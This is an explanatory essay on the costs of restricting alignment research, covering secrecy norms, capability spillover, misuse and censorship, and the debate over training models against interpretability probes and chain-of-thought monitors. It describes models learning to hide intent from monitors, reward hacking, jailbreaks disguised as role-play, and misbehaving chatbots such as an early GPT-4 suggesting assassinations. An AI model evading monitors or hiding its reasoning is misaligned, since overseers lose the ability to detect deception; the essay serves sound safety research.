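# Does restricting alignment research on oversight, interpretability and adversarial training have costs?

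## What is restricted, how, and what would count as a cost

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and on checking whether they do. In much of it, researchers run experiments on models, publish the results and build on each other's methods. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI think parts of this research should be kept secret or not done at all, because the results could make AI more dangerous. Others with the same worry reply that such restrictions hold back the work that safety depends on.

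The two views clashed in February 2026, when Thomas McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, set out a plan in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* to steer what a model learns during training, using tools that read the model's internal computations. Critics objected that developers need those same tools to check a finished model, and that a model trained with them may learn to evade them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, responded two days later in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He did not know whether anyone should use such methods on the most capable models, but he thought it a clear mistake not to do the research that could settle the question. He was worried about a taboo, rather than a law, strong enough to keep researchers from studying a technique as well as from using it.

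### Three areas of research

Developers usually train a model against a signal, such as a label marking an answer as right or a numerical reward for a good one. This works when people can tell good outputs from bad, but it becomes harder at the edge of human knowledge, where experts disagree, make mistakes, or cost too much to consult on every example. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided, often with help from other AI systems. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares the hardest case to a student taking tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The student can learn to earn high marks with answers the student knows are wrong. Similarly, a model that can predict errors in the overseers' rewards can raise its score by exploiting them, and training on those rewards may teach it to do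 so.

Researchers in this area can run small-scale tests of how people might supervise a system more capable than themselves. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment in which Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4, a strong language model, on supervision from the much weaker GPT-2. Unlike people supervising a more capable system, the researchers had the correct answers, so they could check whether GPT-4 copied GPT-2's mistakes or learned to avoid them. In another line of work, researchers give a human judge an AI assistant, use the improved judgments to train a better assistant, and repeat the cycle.

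Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations, to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. A language model has a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. When the model reads a text, it uses the weights to compute further numbers, called activations. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Nanda for 80,000 Hours, described the field as looking at these numbers rather than at the model's replies. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) mentions one simple method, feature importance, in which a researcher varies the inputs one at a time and sees how much the output changes. Other methods aim to reconstruct the algorithm the network has learned.

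One example is a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations. A researcher records the activations while a model writes secure code and again while it writes insecure code, then trains the probe to tell the two apart. Anthropic explains that probes are appealing because a strong model might write flaws too subtle for a weaker model to spot in the text, but has less control over its own activations. A known weakness is that if the researcher had to make up the insecure examples, the probe may fail on insecure code that the model produces on its own.

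Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make a model fail, then training the model on them so that it stops failing. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent when asked outright. A researcher tries disguising the request, perhaps as a role-play or by breaking it into innocent-looking questions. If the chatbot answers, the disguised request is called a jailbreak. The researcher adds it to the training data, paired with the refusal the model should have given, then trains the model again and resumes the search. Software can do much of the searching, though Anthropic observes that people often find simple attacks that automated methods miss.

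These areas overlap in practice. For example, a probe that detects deception comes from interpretability research. If a developer rewards a model when the probe detects no deception, the probe is also a tool for oversight. If the developer also searches for prompts that trigger the probe and trains the model on them, the work is adversarial training too. A rule written for one area may therefore restrict work in another.

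### Four kinds of restriction

A restriction here means any rule, norm or practice that, for safety reasons, stops people from doing safety research, publishing it, or getting access to the models they need for it. A company that withholds its model's weights only to protect trade secrets is not imposing a restriction in this sense, although the effect on outside researchers may be the same. Some cases are hard to classify because motives are often mixed.

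Researchers can do the work and keep the results to themselves. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023) quotes and criticises this policy. Researchers can also limit who sees their results. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan describe options ranging from a private document for a few trusted colleagues, through a post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, to a public preprint and a conference paper. They would first share work with high potential for misuse by capability researchers only with the trusted colleagues.

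Developers can also restrict research by not using a technique, whether or not anyone would publish the results. The best-known version of this restriction comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who said in 2025 that developers should train a model on its final output and never on the tools that reveal how the model arrived there. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes quotes this rule in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026).

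Research can be restricted by limiting access to models or computing power. Interpretability research requires a model's weights or activations, and experiments on large models require a lot of computing power, so whoever controls these decides who can do the work. Developers commonly offer their most capable models through a service that returns text but not activations. Structured access is a compromise in which a developer lets approved researchers study the model through a controlled service without releasing the weights. A developer can also limit its own staff, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it paused training and tool-use evaluations for its most capable models.

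The remaining kind of restriction is legal prohibition. One draft treaty would have states ban research that makes AI systems more capable. The effect on alignment research would depend on which of it the authorities counted as capability research.

These kinds of restriction differ in whom they bind, a point central to *I Would Have Solved Alignment*. A government ban binds even people who don't care about the risks of AI. An agreement among companies binds only the companies that sign it. A single researcher's decision to withhold a paper binds only that researcher, who is probably among the more careful people in the field, while competitors carry on as before.

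### The harms that restrictions aim to prevent

Capability spillover is an advance in capabilities that results from safety research. Hobbhahn and Chan describe several ways interpretability could cause it. A finding might directly improve a model or give a capability researcher an idea, and a good tool for inspecting models might let developers find and fix faults faster. Goodfire says it has halved a language model's hallucinations, which are false statements the model presents as fact, through training informed by interpretability. Fewer hallucinations make a model both safer to rely on and a better product, so safety and capabilities research are hard to separate. Hobbhahn and Chan also suspect that the interpretability tools most useful for alignment would advance capabilities most. If they are right, a policy of withholding whatever might advance capabilities would restrict the best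 safety research most.

A second fear is that monitors will become unreliable once developers train models against them. A monitor is a tool that inspects a model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. Suppose a developer penalises a model in training whenever a monitor detects deception. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer deceiving or by deceiving in a way the monitor misses, and the monitor's score is the same in both cases. Only a held-out monitor, one the developer has never used in training, can still give independent evidence of which happened. Publishing a monitor may be enough to cause this problem, since other developers can then train against it. Hobbhahn and Chan call this leaking the test set, by analogy with exam questions that reach candidates early.

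The third harm is misuse by whoever controls an aligned model. Unlike the others, it would result from alignment succeeding. An aligned model does what its developers or users intend, and they may intend harm. McGrath's example of steering illustrates the problem, although he uses it for another purpose. A model trained on text that works through sums in a pirate's voice learns both arithmetic and pirate talk. Goodfire wants developers to be able to keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate talk, or even use the text to train pirate talk out of the model. Whoever uses such a method chooses which traits to keep, so a government that wanted a model to conceal facts from its citizens could find it as useful as a company that wanted an honest model.

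No single restriction addresses all of these fears. Secrecy may slow spillover, but it does not stop a developer's own staff from training against a monitor they built. A norm against training on monitors protects the monitors but does nothing about an operator with bad aims. So whether a restriction is worth its cost depends partly on which harm it is meant to prevent.

### What counts as a cost

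The most obvious cost is delay. Researchers who cannot see a result, use a technique or open a model take longer to reach the same point, or reach a worse one. How much longer depends on what the research produces. A commenter on Nate Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) argued that if one large insight will solve interpretability, a small closed group might find it without great loss. But if the solution is a good software package, the commenter said, it will improve as thousands of people use it, complain about it and correct it, and secrecy excludes most of those people.

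Duplicated work is related to delay, but it wastes effort even when everyone works at full speed. Two groups that cannot read each other's results may each spend a year on the same dead end. Hobbhahn and Chan expect alignment to need many people who coordinate and combine different approaches, which is difficult when nobody outside a group has seen its work.

Restrictions can also deprive researchers of the criticism that would have exposed their errors. Researchers who expect to publish work harder to make their findings robust, and readers then find the errors they missed. This loss could be serious in safety research, because an uncorrected error may leave a developer trusting a monitor that does not work.

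Restrictions can also lead researchers to leave the field or never enter it. Newcomers seldom receive the private drafts that circulate among trusted colleagues, and academics need to publish to have a career. Some people hold back even when no rule stops them. In a comment that Hobbhahn and Chan collected in 2023, Nanda said that newcomers worried far too much about doing harm with their work. These losses are hard to count because the missing researchers leave no record.

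Finally, a restriction can delay the discovery of a danger. In his 2026 essay, Nanda lists things he does not know about training on model internals, including whether a researcher could still train a new, working probe on a model that had already trained against an old one. Someone can test that on a small model. If nobody does, the first test may be on a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, when a developer adopts the technique for commercial reasons. A critic who replied to Nanda expected developers to use any technique that helped unless someone had already shown that it taught models to hide. The critic meant this as a reason to fear the technique, but it also supports testing the technique on small models first.

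### Why delay is relative, and why a cost does not settle the matter

A delay to safety research does harm only if it leaves less time, or less knowledge, before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose researchers will have adequate safety methods at time S and developers will build a system that needs them at time C. The margin is C − S, which is negative if the system comes first. A restriction that delays the methods by s months and the system by c months changes the margin by c − s. A ban that delayed safety research by six months and capabilities by twelve would add six months to the margin. If only cautious researchers complied, and capabilities slowed by one month, the same six-month delay to safety research would shrink the margin by five months.

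These figures are invented, and the model is crude because safety methods improve gradually rather than arriving on a single date. But it shows why people who agree that a restriction slows safety research can disagree about whether it makes anyone less safe. The commenter on Soares's essay made a similar comparison, preferring a world where capabilities were six months ahead but everyone could and did look inside their models to one that was six months slower and lacked the tools. Soares doubted that openness would turn out so well. He granted that secrecy has "real research costs" and that closing the field in 2023 would hinder its growth. But he expected that interpretability research, if it succeeded, would lead to serious capability improvements before it made AI safe, and that researchers would need to work in private by then.

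A restriction can have costs and still be right, for example when the harm it prevents is larger or harder to undo. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that a researcher can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. They add that a few findings probably account for most of the effect, good or bad, so five harmless papers are weak evidence that the sixth will be harmless. In some cases, withholding an idea does little harm. One reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment* describes an idea that, if true, anyone who builds a highly general AI must eventually find. The commenter would keep the idea private until someone else published it, and only then openly discuss the safety work that depends on it. Until then, other safety researchers go without the idea, and how much that matters depends on how long the wait is and how fast AI capabilities are advancing.

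## The case for holding alignment research back

Most people who make this case think alignment research is valuable but worry about its side effects. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments and foundations that fund alignment work, and describes four ways the work could increase the risks those funders want to reduce. It could advance capabilities faster than safeguards (the "relative progress problem"). It could give decision-makers a false sense of security. It could make a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else (the "dangerous valley"). Or it could make a system obey someone who means harm (the "bad principal problem", where a principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for).

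They thought funders could manage all four problems and that alignment should remain a priority. Others have drawn stronger conclusions. The argument from spillover is based on the relative progress problem, and the argument from misuse on the bad principal problem. False security and the dangerous valley matter most to people who think safety research should stop.

### The argument from spillover

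1. Understanding how a model works helps anyone who wants to improve it, whatever their purpose.
2. Capability teams are larger and richer than safety teams, and can put a published finding to use sooner.
3. Nobody can take back a finding after publishing it.
4. Publishing such findings brings dangerous systems closer by more than it brings forward the methods for making them safe.

If all four premises hold, researchers should keep these findings away from capability teams.

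Premise 1 is easiest to see in interpretability, where a tool for finding a model's faults works as well on algebra mistakes as on deception. One reader who replied to Nate Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* thought the problem was more fundamental. To learn how a system could keep its values while improving itself, researchers would have to experiment with self-improving systems, and a reckless developer could then use what they learned about self-improvement.

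Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, used premise 2 to argue that almost any idea about AI may be harmful to spread. More people, with far more resources, are trying to build superintelligence of any kind than to build an aligned one, which Leake considers harder. Another of Soares's readers gave a reason to expect capability teams to take more interest in safety findings over time. Apart from increases in scale, most advances had come from tinkering with a model's design and seeing what helped. As models become more expensive, so does tinkering, and interpretability is an obvious place to look for ideas instead.

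Premise 3 is a reason for caution when a finding's effects are uncertain. But withholding the finding is not fully reversible either, because other researchers cannot recover the time they lost waiting. If dangerous systems are close, that delay may be as hard to undo as a leak.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is also the hardest to establish. Secrecy widens the margin only if it delays dangerous systems more than it delays safety methods. Soares acknowledged that open sharing could in principle both bring advanced AI sooner and improve the odds of surviving it. He suspected that it did not improve those odds in practice, but he gave no estimate.

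His advice was therefore conditional. He supported interpretability research and guessed that in 2023 the field was not close to findings that would significantly improve capabilities. Until it was, he thought, researchers did not need to make their work private, and people campaigning for secrecy should first focus on the capability research that others were publishing openly. He conceded that secrecy has costs and said the tradeoff was not his to make. He mainly wanted people to remain willing to discuss it.

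To reduce the drawbacks of secrecy, Soares proposed a network of researchers from different organisations who would share their findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Members would still get criticism and avoid duplicating work, though newcomers and outsiders would not. A reader suggested running the network with non-disclosure agreements, a central list of trusted people and organisations, and several levels of security for communication. The promise would be hard to enforce, because a member can take a job at a less careful company and nobody can observe where an idea came from.

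Another reader warned that if the most worried researchers hold back, the fastest progress may come from teams who think more capable systems will turn out aligned anyway. This objection applies less to researchers who keep working in private than to those who stop, but both have less influence on what others build.

Secrecy would also solve only part of the relative progress problem. Guest and colleagues described four routes from alignment work to greater capabilities, and only one depends on other people learning a finding. Another route is that alignment makes products more useful, which brings in money for the next training run and gives developers better tools for their own research. A company that published nothing would still have both advantages. Capability researchers can also present their projects as safety work to obtain grants and computing power, and warnings about how powerful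 AI may become can encourage people to build it.

For this reason, Guest and colleagues' first recommended remedy was to choose projects carefully. They argued that public funders should prefer work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much more useful it makes AI. Their examples include detecting when a system behaves in unfamiliar ways, and building models that show a dangerous failure so that researchers can study it under controlled conditions. They also suggested sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards, but warned that this would make the findings harder to check and build on, and would often be the wrong choice.

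### The case for stopping safety research

Some people go further and argue that all or most safety research should stop. The dangerous valley is one way safety work could do harm without any spillover. Suppose a developer would gain $10 billion by releasing a system and lose $100 billion if the system caused a catastrophe. A self-interested developer will release it once the chance of catastrophe falls below 10 per cent. Suppose also that society would gain $20 billion from the release but lose $10 trillion in a catastrophe, so release is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below 0.2 per cent. With these invented figures, researchers who cut the risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent leave society worse off, because the developer now releases a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, at an expected net cost to society of $480 billion.

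A false sense of security can cause harm more gradually. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved in blatantly misaligned ways in public. Guest and colleagues thought Microsoft could have prevented much of this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. They also thought Microsoft's failure to do so may have been good for the world. The public learned about misalignment with little harm done, whereas a well-behaved chatbot might have reassured people about future systems on which RLHF would not work.

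Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) developed a more general argument in *AI Safety*, beginning with a rock climber who you are certain will fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. You should not give it to her, because a higher fall does more damage. For AI, they define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If such a failure is certain, if we should expect more damage from a more powerful system, and if safety measures delay the first failure until systems are more powerful, then safety measures make the expected outcome worse.

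The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, since the argument appears sound but its conclusion is hard to believe, and they ask which premise to give up. One option is to limit the damage a failing system can do. Another is to count all the effects of safety measures, including the benefits of AI and the lessons of a failure, rather than only the first disaster. A third is to deny that failure is certain. The philosophers reply to the third that safety would have to improve faster than danger grows, while relying on fallible people and equipment. They add that near-perfect control becomes harder with each improvement, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without precision.

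Those are reasons to expect a failure eventually, but the argument works only if eventual failure is nearly certain. Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of ever having a catastrophe from 90 to 50 per cent, but makes the catastrophe 1.5 times as bad if it comes. If the original catastrophe counts as one unit of damage, the expected damage falls from 0.9 to 0.75, so the measure is worth having even though it makes the worst case worse.

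Another, more practical argument for a halt is that most current safety research fixes the easy faults of present-day models. Companies get the fixes for free, sell more reliable products and spend the money on larger models, whose remaining faults are harder to understand.

The main objection to halting safety research is that it would slow capabilities only slightly. Suppose ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and that they are equally able. If all the safety researchers switched to capabilities, they would speed up that field by only a tenth. The accidental help they give while working on safety should be smaller still, so a halt would slow capabilities by less than a tenth while ending safety research completely.

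The same reasoning counts against broad secrecy. Suppose dangerous systems and adequate safety methods would both arrive in ten years. Secrecy that removed the largest spillover these assumptions allow would delay the systems to year eleven, but if it also halved the speed of safety research, the methods would take twenty years.

This objection uses premise 2 to argue against the people who rely on it. The more capability researchers there are, the less difference one more source of ideas makes. For this reason, Guest and colleagues doubted that accidental insights were a major effect of alignment work. But counting researchers may understate spillover. A safety researcher may find something that a capability team would not have looked for, and a technique that makes models pleasant to use may attract investment out of proportion to the work behind it. Finding out how often this has happened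 requires looking at the historical record.

The two sides also disagree about the value of solving easy problems. Defenders of current research say that engineers usually work up to hard problems by solving easier ones, and that nobody could have landed a rocket on a barge without first learning to control simpler machines. Beyond general progress, supporters of a halt want a reason to think that today's work speeds up safe advanced AI more than dangerous AI, and they doubt that most researchers could give one.

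### The argument from misuse

The argument from misuse does not depend on alignment research making AI more capable.

5. An aligned system does what the people who control it want.
6. Some people who control powerful AI, now or later, will want to do serious harm.
7. They could not carry out a large plan through a system that did not reliably follow their aims.
8. Many techniques that make a system follow good aims can also make it follow bad ones.

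Progress in alignment can raise the risk of catastrophic misuse while lowering the risk that AI will act against everyone's wishes.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examined a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that surpasses humans at virtually every intellectual task. An AGI with goals that nobody intended would probably seek power and resources, because these help with almost any goal, and it might disempower humanity to get them. An aligned AGI could give whoever controls it the same power over everyone else.

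Alignment does not by definition lead to misuse, because an AGI could in principle be aligned with the interests of every being that matters morally. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat the tradeoff between the risks of misalignment and misuse as dependent on the alignment technique. But they doubt that such broad goals would last, because someone who controls the system can often use the same techniques to give it different goals.

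RLHF is one such technique. Another is constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, replacing much of the human feedback. Its inventors acknowledged in 2022 that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". A third is representation engineering, which changes a model's activations while it runs and can be used to make the model either more or less honest.

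The risk also depends on how closely a system follows its controller. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system statically aligned if it shares its controller's present goals but may not follow when those goals change, and dynamically aligned if it keeps up with every change. Dynamic alignment is more dangerous when the controller has a long and evolving plan, but static alignment can become misalignment as people change their minds. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. This raises the same problem, because a system that accepts correction from anyone in control will accept it from a thief or a dictator.

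Guest and colleagues say that aligning a system with its developer usually makes misuse by ordinary users less likely, because the developer does not want the system to help a terrorist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply, in effect, that training a system to be helpful makes it useful to the terrorist, and that users keep finding ways around the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

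An early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests, illustrates both points. Guest and colleagues recount that when a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI never intended to release that version and later trained the model to be less harmful. This additional alignment work reduced misuse compared with the early version, but alignment training as a whole may have increased misuse compared with a model that had received none and could barely follow instructions.

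Adversarial training may be less open to this objection. It is one way to pursue robustness, meaning that a system keeps behaving as intended on unusual or hostile inputs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think robustness research is a good candidate for reducing the tradeoff, because it makes a system's existing behaviour more stable without giving it new aims. That is reassuring if the developer is benign and the danger comes from users, but if the developer has trained the model to serve a dictator, robustness makes that behaviour more stable too.

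### Censorship as a present-day example

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, focus on the misuse of existing AI systems to withhold or distort information. They recognise that societies disagree about what counts as misuse, but they include any use that violates internationally recognised human rights, or that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. They describe three stages at which someone can control what a model tells people.

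Developers can first intervene before training, by removing unwanted material from the text a model will learn from. This is expensive but is the most thorough method, since a model cannot report facts it never encountered unless someone supplies them later. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Chinese companies removed problematic material and compiled lists of politically sensitive keywords. Censorship of public text also affects developers who do not want to censor. Researchers have found that Western models withhold information when users write in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese state's influence on the text available in that script.

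A developer can also train the finished model to prefer some answers and refuse certain questions. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The easiest ways to control a model's answers work while people are using it, and they are quick but crude. A developer can add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, or use a separate program to block certain answers. Journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's model Grok, and Grok's behaviour soon changed, apparently because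 of new hidden instructions. Some of the changes also led it to praise Hitler.

These cases are good evidence for premise 8, that the same methods serve different aims, but weaker evidence that holding back alignment research would have prevented the censorship. Keyword lists and hidden instructions require little research, and a government can ban foreign models, an objection that Ball and Hackemann themselves discuss. But training a model to refuse thousands of political questions relies more directly on methods that alignment researchers developed.

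Ball and Hackemann nevertheless reject a halt to alignment research. They cite reported suicides that they attribute to missing or faulty alignment, and they warn that criminals and terrorists could do more harm with models that lacked safeguards. They also expect the need for alignment to grow as AI systems act with less human supervision. They do consider the opposite view, that jailbreaks help people under censorship reach forbidden information, much as virtual private networks help them get around internet controls. Anyone who accepts that view has a reason to oppose adversarial training in particular, because it is meant to prevent jailbreaks.

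Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also do not call for a halt to alignment research. They write that using alignment techniques could still be right even if it always increased the risk of misuse, provided it reduced the risk of an AI takeover enough. They ask researchers to add a short assessment of possible misuse to technical papers, and to look for safety methods that reduce the risk of a takeover without giving anyone precise control over a model's behaviour.

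### Why the two arguments lead to different restrictions

The spillover argument is about who learns a method, while the misuse argument is about who controls the models it is used on. Suppose researchers invent a reliable way to remove a chosen trait from a model. If capability teams could use the method to build stronger models, the natural restriction for someone worried about spillover is to keep it secret, perhaps within a network like the one Soares proposed.

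Keeping an alignment technique secret does little to prevent misuse if its inventors work for the company or government that intends to misuse it. Secrecy may even help that company or government, because outsiders cannot tell which traits the developer removed from a model. Ball and Hackemann therefore want more disclosure. They want developers to show independent auditors how they aligned a model, and researchers to build tests for censorship and political bias that work without the developer's cooperation.

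Someone worried about misuse will instead want limits on who can train, modify or run powerful models. To address the bad principal problem, Guest and colleagues recommended that governments license the development of such models and control access to large computing clusters. They thought it even more important to keep malicious actors from obtaining the weights of existing models. In 2023, anyone with the weights of a large language model could remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars on consumer-grade computers. Structured access would make this harder for outsiders, but the developer would keep full control.

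Limits of this kind do little about spillover, since a licensed, law-abiding company can still use a published paper to build a more capable model. Some measures could reduce both kinds of risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest easing competition between developers and requiring outside experts to assess a model before its release. But these measures apply to developers and leave alignment researchers free to work and publish.

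People who worry about misuse also disagree about how many actors should control powerful AI. Guest and colleagues would limit the number, though they acknowledge that this may concentrate power. Ball and Hackemann want many competing providers, so that users can switch away from a censored model. If each of fifty independent actors had a 2 per cent chance of being malicious, there would be about a 64 per cent chance that at least one was. How much that matters depends on the harm a single actor could do. Competition lets people leave a dishonest chatbot, but it would not protect them from someone who used an aligned system to make a biological weapon.

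## The case against training on what monitors detect

Neither secrecy nor limits on access would stop a developer from training a model against the developer's own monitors. Some people think developers should never do this, because they would lose their means of telling whether a model is safe. A few would prefer that nobody even research how to do it.

### Why a monitor must stay out of training

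Suppose a developer has 100 models, of which 20 are deceptive, and a monitor flags 18 of the deceptive models and 4 of the honest ones. If the developer discards every flagged model, 78 remain, of which only 2 are deceptive. Suppose the developer instead trains the flagged models until the monitor stops flagging them. If this makes half of the 18 deceptive models honest and teaches the other half to deceive in ways the monitor misses, all 100 models pass and 11 are deceptive.

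The training in this invented case cut the number of deceptive models from 20 to 11, but it also made the monitor useless. Before the training, 95 per cent of honest models and only 10 per cent of deceptive ones passed, so a pass was strong evidence of honesty. Afterwards every model passed, so a pass was no longer evidence of honesty. A held-out monitor could still find some of the 11 remaining deceptive models if it can detect deception that the first monitor misses.

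In practice no company will throw away an expensive model because of one alarm. Its engineers will look for the cause, change the training and try again. If they repeat this until the monitor raises no alarm, they may simply end up with a model whose faults the monitor misses. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty at every step of training, but even a held-out monitor can become less reliable with repeated use.

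### Written reasoning, probes and jailbreaks

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, is the easiest thing to monitor because people can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text at some point. For hard enough tasks, the text therefore contains information that the model uses, although people may not be able to understand it. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, adds that models have difficulty leaving information out even when instructed to, and lists training pressure among the things that could end this.

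In March 2025, OpenAI reported in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" can teach it to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave. The company advised developers not to put strong pressure on the chain of thought of frontier models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, welcomed the advice and gave such training its popular name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had made the argument in 2022, writing that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability".

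The advice is hard to follow completely. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes a case in which OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought. If users can see the reasoning when they rate an answer, their ratings affect the reasoning too. Companies want to show the reasoning because users like reading it, but then they also want it to be presentable. Mowshowitz suggested having a model first decide in a short hidden passage whether its full reasoning was safe to show, so that nobody would need to train the rest to look good. He also quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who agreed with OpenAI's advice but warned against treating it as a solution, because a sufficiently clever deceptive model could keep its deception out of the text without being trained to.

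Probes matter because they might reveal deception that appears in neither a model's answers nor its written reasoning. But once a developer has trained a model against a probe, a low score could mean either that the model isn't deceptive or that it has learned to evade the probe, and people cannot read the activations directly to find out which.

In adversarial training, the search for jailbreaks acts as the monitor. When the search stops finding them, the model may have learned to refuse dangerous requests in general, or only those disguised in the ways this search tends to produce. OpenAI similarly worried that fixing only the faults its monitor could find might push a model towards faults the monitor could not find, though the company had seen no evidence of this. A developer can keep some testers and search methods out of training and use them only for a final check. But once the developer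 trains on the jailbreaks they find, the next check needs new testers or new methods.

### The dispute over Goodfire

Goodfire's plan to steer training with interpretability tools looked to many readers like the forbidden technique. McGrath argued in the company's essay that the plan would avoid "fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that works out how each weight should change). If a model can only learn the training data by using some concept, it will find a new way to represent that concept each time a developer removes it. Goodfire therefore wants to choose among the different things a model could learn from the data, rather than try to block a concept the model needs.

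In the LessWrong discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, one reader replied that this would help only if researchers could correctly interpret every part of what a model was learning, because otherwise the pressure would move to the parts they did not understand.

McGrath took the worry about monitors seriously and proposed dividing the tools into two groups. Developers would train with tools that need little compute, which have to run constantly, and save those that need more for a thorough examination before release. The second group might include activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. He acknowledged that the most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that violated it might escape several of them at once.

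In *themanxloiner's shortform*, themanxloiner asked how much it mattered that Goodfire had raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. A critic answered that Goodfire's "whole value proposition" was to measure misalignment and train against the measurement, and that this would make interpretability harder. McGrath replied that he would endorse such methods in a frontier training run only if someone found a strong solution to the problem of keeping training and testing tools separate. He also promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence.

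The critic asked how that promise fitted with selling to the leading AI companies, which openly pursue that aim. McGrath thought they would make terrible customers because there are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and each could learn the method and then do without Goodfire. But he would not rule out selling to them. Goodfire might want to sell monitoring tools, or modest improvements such as fewer hallucinations. A method that met all his conditions would also be useless if nobody applied it to the models that mattered. The critic pointed out that a frontier company could buy Goodfire.

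By the end, the two agreed more than the technique's name suggests. The critic was now "substantially in favor" of research into how much damage such training does, but did not trust a company to do that research if it had commercial reasons to want a reassuring answer.

### Nanda's answer

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguishes several techniques that the public argument had treated as one. A developer can add a probe's score to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, so that training directly calculates how to change the weights to lower the score. A developer can instead make the score part of the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model learns which outputs earn more, but training does not calculate weight changes through the probe. Or the developer can alter the activations during training by adding or removing (ablating)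 a direction that represents some concept. In each case, the developer can keep the tool fixed or update it as the model changes.

Nanda worries more about updating the probe during training than about keeping it frozen. He thinks that after training against a frozen probe, a researcher could probably train a new one that works. But if the developer retrains the probe every 100 steps, training penalises each new way the model represents the concept, and the model may end up with a representation that no probe can read. He admitted that retraining would probably also make the technique more effective.

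A commenter objected that if a model stays readable after one change, it will probably stay readable after the next, so each retraining is no riskier than the first. Nanda replied that repeated retraining puts far more pressure on whether the model can be probed. Even if each round is no riskier than the first, a 2 per cent chance of losing readability per round would become about an 87 per cent chance over 100 rounds.

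The purpose of the training matters too. Nanda expected little harm to later checks if a developer used these methods to stop a model from adding needless error handling to its code, or to help it adapt to a user's culture. He was less sure about training against reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. That training might damage a developer's ability to detect deception in general.

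Nanda's broader complaint was that critics were holding one method to a standard that they did not apply to others. All training pushes a model towards something measurable that stands in for good behaviour. By convention, developers train on a model's behaviour, avoid training on its chain of thought and ignore its activations. Nanda saw no fundamental reason to treat behaviour and activations differently. Activations might even let developers train for things that behaviour cannot show, such as whether a model acted for the right reasons or only because it knew that someone was watching.

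He also doubted that the critics had a working check to protect, because he did not trust any existing lie detector and regarded the interpretability work in Anthropic's published assessments of its models as experimental. This weakens the case for giving up a useful training method today. It weakens the case less for the future, because a check that does not work yet may become the only one that can catch a more capable model.

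Nanda's reasons for separating research from deployment were mainly practical. Frontier developers have highly optimised training systems, and he thought they wouldn't rebuild them to use activations unless the gains were large. One commenter disagreed and estimated that the work would take a few days. Nanda conceded that putting a probe's score into the reward would be "fairly annoying" rather than very annoying. If the commenter is right, a published method could reach frontier training faster than Nanda expected.

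### Who has to show harm

Another critic denied that training on activations was being unfairly held to a stricter standard than other training. The critic argued that a developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check its chain of thought and then its activations, but one who trains on the activations and stops seeing signs of bad behaviour has nothing left to check.

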